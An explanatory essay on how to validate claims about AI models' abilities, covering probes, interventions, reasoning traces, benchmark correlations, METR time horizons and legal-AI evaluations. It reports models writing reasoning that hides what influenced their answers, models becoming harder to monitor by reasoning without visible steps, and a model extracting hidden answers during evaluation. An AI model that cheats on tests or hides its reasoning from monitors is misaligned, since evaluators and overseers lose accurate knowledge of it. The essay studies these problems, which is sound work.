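A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next. In probing, researchers train a small separate program (the probe) to predict some quantity from these activations, then check its accuracy on activations not used in training. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the quantity.

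Finding information with a probe is weak evidence on its own, because the network may never use that information. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. For example, it could learn to add 23 and 34 from their digits, and would then find "57" in a network that had only copied the question. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design and compare the results.

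In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations partway through the calculation and let the remaining layers finish. Suppose they find the activations that seem to hold the first number in "23 + 34" and change them to what they would be for 24. If the network uses those activations to add, it should now output 58. The prediction has to be this specific because almost any damage to a network changes its output. An intervention comes closest to what Borsboom's causal account of validity requires, since it tests whether a change inside the model changes its answers.

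### A network trained on Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *Emergent World Representations* on a small network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player board game on an 8 × 8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The team trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E6, without the rules or a picture of the board.

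After training, the move the model rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain this result. The team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

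The network might have been tracking the board, or it might have learned many correlations between moves. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. In the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network.

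Those probes could combine the activations in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, and the team concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work well on the same network if researchers label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers looked for the wrong description of the information.

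For the intervention, the team adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from white to black on E6. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The team also tried 1,000 boards that cannot arise in any legal game and so could not have appeared in training. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the network computed legal moves from an internal board.

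The changes had to cover several layers. In one example, the team changed a disc's colour in a single layer, and the next layer restored the original colour. An intervention that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use the information, because the network may contain another copy.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the probing with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, and the features they learned were very similar, so the first result was not peculiar to one network. Together these experiments refute the claim that next-token training can teach only surface correlations. But the Othello researchers knew exactly what to look for, and nobody has an equally clear list of the internal states a network should have if it "reasons".

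### Good predictors without a good map

A network can also predict very well without much of a model of its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows to show that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a network represents the board internally. In this version, players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random holds no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal, because columns are rarely full.

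They propose two stricter tests that use only the model's outputs. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different situations, the model allows continuations after one that it rules out after the other.

The team trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random wandering. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The last column below shows the results when the team replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one 10% of the time.

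| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating the same place alike | Score for telling places apart | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Varied shortest | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a network can navigate reliably. A probe could nearly always read off the network's location, but the network did very badly when a detour took it off its usual routes. Some of the third network's advantage may come from its larger training set of 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the first. But the second network had 31 million and did no better than the first, so the variety of the routes probably matters more than their number.

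How much the flaws in the third network's map matter depends on the claim being tested. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the network's directions, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map reconstructed from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate. Yet the network completed 74% of its routes when the team replaced three-quarters of its turns at random. These results strongly support the claim that it can find its way after a detour, but it would be wrong to say that it had learned the map of Manhattan.

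The team also tested two Othello-GPT networks. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and coped with nearly any forced move. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, failed both tests and broke down as soon as it faced unexpected moves. Earlier probe results had suggested this weakness, since even the best probe misread about 9.4% of that network's squares, or six per board. Evidence that one network has an internal board therefore doesn't necessarily apply to others, including those trained on different data.

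Language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, and it scored only 21% on treating the two sets alike. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can't infer from this how current models would do, but the test would be easy to repeat.

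### What a network carries over to a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained a network on a small amount of data from a new task and examined its predictions for the rest. Astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's geometric rules before Newton explained them with a law of gravity, which also applied to other problems. A network that had learned Newton's law should likewise learn related tasks quickly.

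Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then retrained it to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which leaves out the distance between the planet and the sun. The software found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

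The network's failure is good evidence that accurate predictions don't imply an understanding of physics. Kepler's success shows that orbits can be predicted without forces, so nothing in particular about training would have led the network to learn them. The failure is much weaker evidence about a chatbot trained on physics textbooks, because this network was trained only on coordinates.

The 2025 study also covered Othello. When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. On a new task, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. These results suggest that networks may keep little more of the board than they need to choose legal moves, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' intervention showing that a network used its internal board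 to choose them. Vafa and colleagues cite other work in which networks trained on Othello and on arithmetic relied on large collections of separate rules of thumb.

The claim that a network can predict legal moves can still be true if the network relies on rules of thumb, because enough good rules may cover every position in the claim. Showing that it has learned the game in a way that will help with other questions about the board requires testing it on those questions.

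### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Othello-GPT is tiny and only predicts Othello moves, but researchers at Anthropic have also intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's activations into simpler components called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. They traced how the features influenced one another in a simplified copy of the model, then checked their conclusions by changing features in the original.

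In one experiment, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

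A probe alone might have found that the model was associating words with "grab it", but the intervention also showed that changing the intended last word changed the words leading up to it. This result refutes the argument that a model cannot plan because it produces one token at a time. It does not show that pretraining alone taught the model to plan, since Claude had also been through post-training. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also much simpler than planning a trip or a research project.

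The team also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the answer was in the low nineties. Another computed the last digit from the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active in very different text, such as a list of references where the year of a journal could be calculated from its volume number. This is evidence against the model looking up whole sums in a memorised table, although it may use a small table for the last digit.

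When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and so on. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. It probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, from practice at predicting answers. A model's account of its own method is therefore not good evidence of how it works.

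These findings are narrow. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of the computation. The published examples are mainly cases where the method worked. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort, whereas current models may write thousands of tokens of reasoning. For now, this kind of internal evidence can show that a process happens in a model, but not how often.

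### Written reasoning as evidence

Most testers cannot look inside the leading models because the developers keep the parameters private. Nwadike and colleagues argue that this is a good reason to score the reasoning a model writes out. A final answer could come from a search, a shortcut or memory, and a written trace gives an outsider something to check. The trace can also be a program the model wrote, which a tester can run, or an agent's record of its tool use, which a tester can replay to see whether the results match what the agent reported.

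Researchers can more easily check whether the steps a model writes are correct than whether the model relied on them. Software can redo the arithmetic or verify a proof, and for some competition problems, people have marked large numbers of model-written steps as right or wrong. Nwadike and colleagues advise treating the result as weaker evidence when only a grader's judgement is available.

A model's written steps may have little to do with how it reached its answer. For example, if a prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model might choose B for that reason, then write a plausible argument for B that never mentions the professor. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which prompts influenced answers but the explanations didn't reveal this, and others in which the answer stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. Later work found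 similar problems in models trained to reason at length.

Claude explained its addition after answering, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Steps written before an answer can contribute to it, and PaLM's did, since its scores rose only when the steps came first.

A tester can check for this by editing the text. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model might write that there are 96 cookies and then divide by 16. The tester changes 96 to 112 and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the written number, it should now answer 7. If it still answers 6, it may not have used the written step. But it may also have corrected the error, much as Othello-GPT restored a disc that researchers had changed in one layer. The tester should therefore check whether the continuation contains an explicit correction, which is a sign of careful work. If the model answers 6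 without one, that is a reason to distrust the trace.

Nwadike and colleagues reply to the objection that some of these tests are too strict because they count a trace as unfaithful whenever it leaves out something that affected the answer. A trace can be incomplete and still contain steps that the model needed. They conclude that researchers should measure how far a model relies on its written steps and train models to rely on them more. That seems a sensible aim, but until testers measure this reliance for a given model and task, a convincing trace is mainly evidence that the model can write a correct solution.

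### Hard problems without visible steps

The written reasoning of the strongest models is becoming less informative. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, one of several changes that make AI agents harder to oversee. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

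Without writing out steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the same student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty for people and may not reflect how much computation a network needs.

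Better pretraining seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some changes to the network's design had the same effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. If these trends continue, written reasoning will reveal less about what a model did, because more of it will reflect what the model was trained or told to write.

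This means a tester cannot take a lack of visible steps as a sign of recall or guessing, or assume that a model needed the steps it wrote for an easier problem. The argument that a search of unlimited length needs written steps could still hold, because a 40-minute problem may fit within the fixed computation available for each token.

One practical check is to test the model on the same items with and without written reasoning. If it solves 90% with it and 20% without it, the writing probably helps the model reach the answer on most of the items, and the steps are worth reading closely. If it solves 90% either way, the steps may be an explanation added for the reader, and even flawless steps are poor evidence of how the model found the answer.

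## Checking scores against other tests and real use

Testers can compare a model's score on one test with its scores on others, and with how well it does real work, even if they can't look inside the model. If two tests both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on the two reasoning tests should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on a test of something else, such as factual knowledge. Psychologists call this discriminant validity.

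Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 to check both at once by measuring several traits with several methods. For example, a tester could write a multiple-choice test and an essay test for reasoning, and another of each for knowledge. If the multiple-choice reasoning test ranked models more like the multiple-choice knowledge test than like the essay reasoning test, its scores would depend more on format than on ability.

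### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea and ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled 17 of the benchmarks with one of four abilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation) and the other 39 with one of seven safety topics, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They then dropped eight benchmarks. Four hardly separated the best model from the median one, and the other four ranked models differently from an earlier study, probably because the prompts differed. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

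They also compared results item by item, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest formula gives the chance that a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the team hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once using a single ability value (θ) per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate θ for each. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, separate values should predict better. The team scored the predictions by the chance that a random right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

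| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two on refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Two on refusing harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One on harmful requests, one on harmless | 0.062 |

By this measure, a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark were slightly more alike than two reasoning benchmarks. The rankings showed a similar pattern, with only summarisation differing from the other abilities. A company that publishes a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may therefore be publishing much the same information twice.

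The last row shows that the method can detect a difference when there is one, but doesn't prove that the two kinds of refusal are separate traits. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other, and the version with one θ can't represent that.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results, and some pairs of bias or refusal benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A topic like bias may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't treat the conflicting results as proof that the benchmarks are bad.

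A shared format can predict agreement between benchmarks better than a shared label. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the team estimated how strongly each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by another model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. With only two formats, model-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058. These figures are hard to interpret alone because some labels and formats tend to occur together. Clearer evidence comes from one multiple-choice test of refusal, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the free-response tests of refusal.

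A benchmark can also measure something other than what its label says. BBQ is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A model's BBQ accuracy may therefore rise only because it reads more carefully.

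The team published its data, so anyone designing a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and make these comparisons with little extra work.

### One general ability, or just size?

A general factor could also explain the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. It could raise a model's scores on every capability benchmark, even if each benchmark also measured its own ability well. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores rise together in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for a general factor. They suggest removing the largest common component from all the scores and checking whether the labels then separate.

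Some evidence supports such a factor. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests in which Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor. The factor may not last, though. Reynolds also cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks, where the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived.

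Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for model size. The data are scores for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so size explains some of the agreement between subtasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

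Kearns compares two existing methods with a new one. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that subtask, and it ignores size. Observational scaling laws summarise the scores with principal component analysis, which makes no allowance for such errors, and use the summary to predict other scores. Kearns's structured capabilities model has two parts:

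ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

score = weighted sum of abilities + error specific to the subtask

The weight w says how strongly an ability grows with size. Kearns first transforms the scores with a longer item response formula, which allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.2 with five options, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. The transformation matters because scores flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100%.

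To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time, fitted each method on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%.

| Method | Uses model size | Allows for error in each subtask | Share of the largest factor | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | No | Yes | 72% | Not tested |
| Observational scaling laws | No | No | At least 73% | 1.473 |
| Size alone | Yes | No | None | 3.561 |
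| Structured capabilities | Yes | Yes | 41% | 1.156 |

In the structured model, the next two factors had shares of 36% and 14%. The three factors were partly interpretable. The largest was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on following several steps.

The results don't quite support Kearns's conclusion that adding size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion. A version with the transformed scores but without size also split the dominant factor, into shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curved relationship between ability and score seems to have caused the split. All three factors also rise with size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a general ability could still lie behind them. Adding size did improve the fit on two standard measures that penalise complexity, though the raw fit was slightly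 worse.

The structured model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. The model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Both methods predicted much better than model size alone. The best-supported conclusion is that testers should check what else a general factor correlates with before interpreting it as intelligence.

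### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Tests can agree with one another and still fail to predict what models do. Reynolds describes work by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological tests designed for people. As theory predicts, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the test scores did not correctly predict how the models ranked by their behaviour on matched tasks. For both sexism and racism, models with higher scores tended to show less of that bias in the tasks.

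A score is easier to connect to use if it has a real-world unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The team pays experts to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the fit as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

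P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(ln h − ln t)</sup>)

where t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. This is an item response curve in which human time sets the difficulty.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who needs more reliability can look at the 80% horizon, which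 is shorter. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The original paper found that the horizons of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

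Long horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore used a new set with much longer tasks.

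Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers or information about the hidden tests. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected cheating and whether they counted runs with cheating as failures.

### Does the horizon predict useful work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph of rising horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns against that inference. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can score them. The people whose times METR uses are also new to each task, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using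 a computer, though often with less reliable data. Horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly.

The gap is clearest on tasks whose answers a program can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

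*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a broader index of scores, which could account for part of the gap. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress, so a constant gap would delay models' ability to do long real-world tasks, not prevent it. The more serious objection is Naam's finding that the gap is growing, because the horizon for OpenAI's internal work rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

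Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a model's change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it (accept it into the code). A change can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable, for instance because it duplicates existing code or is hard to read. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in the company's own comparison. This score is better evidence than a time horizon about whether a software team could use the model's work, but it doesn't show how long a task the model can handle.

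An employer can also test models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

The most direct way to test a claim that a model helps people is to have some of them use it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, reaching it 1.8 times as fast. This result covers only one task, and because nobody worked without AI, it does not show how much either model helped in total.

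### Two sound studies that do not connect

Few organisations test the whole path from a benchmark to finished work. Others usually combine a developer's test of the model with someone else's study of how people use it. Reynolds argues that the combined conclusion can be unsupported even when the test and the study are both sound.

The main example is legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts are in the prompt. A company builds a product that searches a legal database and drafts memos, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in those drafts. The reviewed memos could still be unreliable if the product misses an important case in 20% of its searches. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts, so a fifth of the finished memos could be seriously wrong.

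Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here the system changes from a model to a product, and the outcome from correct answers to invented citations.

Combining studies can give a wrong prediction even when they match on all five points. Suppose two products each draft memos for the same 100 requests. The one with the lower benchmark score produces 40 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 39. The one with the higher score produces 10, mostly with missing cases, and lawyers catch 6. Overall, they catch 45 of 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that rate to both products predicts that four defective drafts remain for the lower-scoring one and one for the higher-scoring one. The actual numbers are one and four, so the product with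 the higher benchmark score has more defective memos after review.

In symbols, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the reviewed memo. The correct prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

with the sum taken over the possible states of the draft. A study that pools all the products estimates P(Z | D), which leaves out B. Using it in the formula is safe only if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score tells nothing more about how well review will work.

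Vendors of legal AI tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted legal sources. In a paper published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and reported that both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. The vendors' mistake was simpler than the one in Reynolds's argument, because they had inferred the result from the design without measuring it.

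A law firm can avoid much of the problem by testing the finished work. Reynolds imagines an Ontario firm that samples 200 requests of each of two kinds, has lawyers review the drafts, and accepts at most 3% defective memos. The results are invented:

| Request | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a termination clause enforceable? | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
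| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

The firm could use the product for termination clauses but not for notice periods, without deciding whether the underlying model can "reason about law". Its study would not validate the developer's benchmark, because the firm tested only one product. Checking whether benchmark scores predict defects would require testing several products with different scores.

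Developers can make such checks easier by publishing results for each item, since an average can hide the failures that matter to a user. In one data set that Reynolds examines, adding irrelevant text to questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual items rose or fell by nearly seven points on average.

Michael Kane's account of validity arguably already requires evidence for every step from a score to its use. Reynolds agrees that Kane's framework has room for these checks and doesn't claim to have found a gap in it. But Kane's warning about the weakest link in a chain applies only if the steps are connected, and when different organisations produce the studies, somebody has to establish that first. Reynolds therefore contributes a checking procedure more than a new principle. The procedure could still be useful, because a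 developer and a law firm can each do careful work without either being responsible for the step between them.
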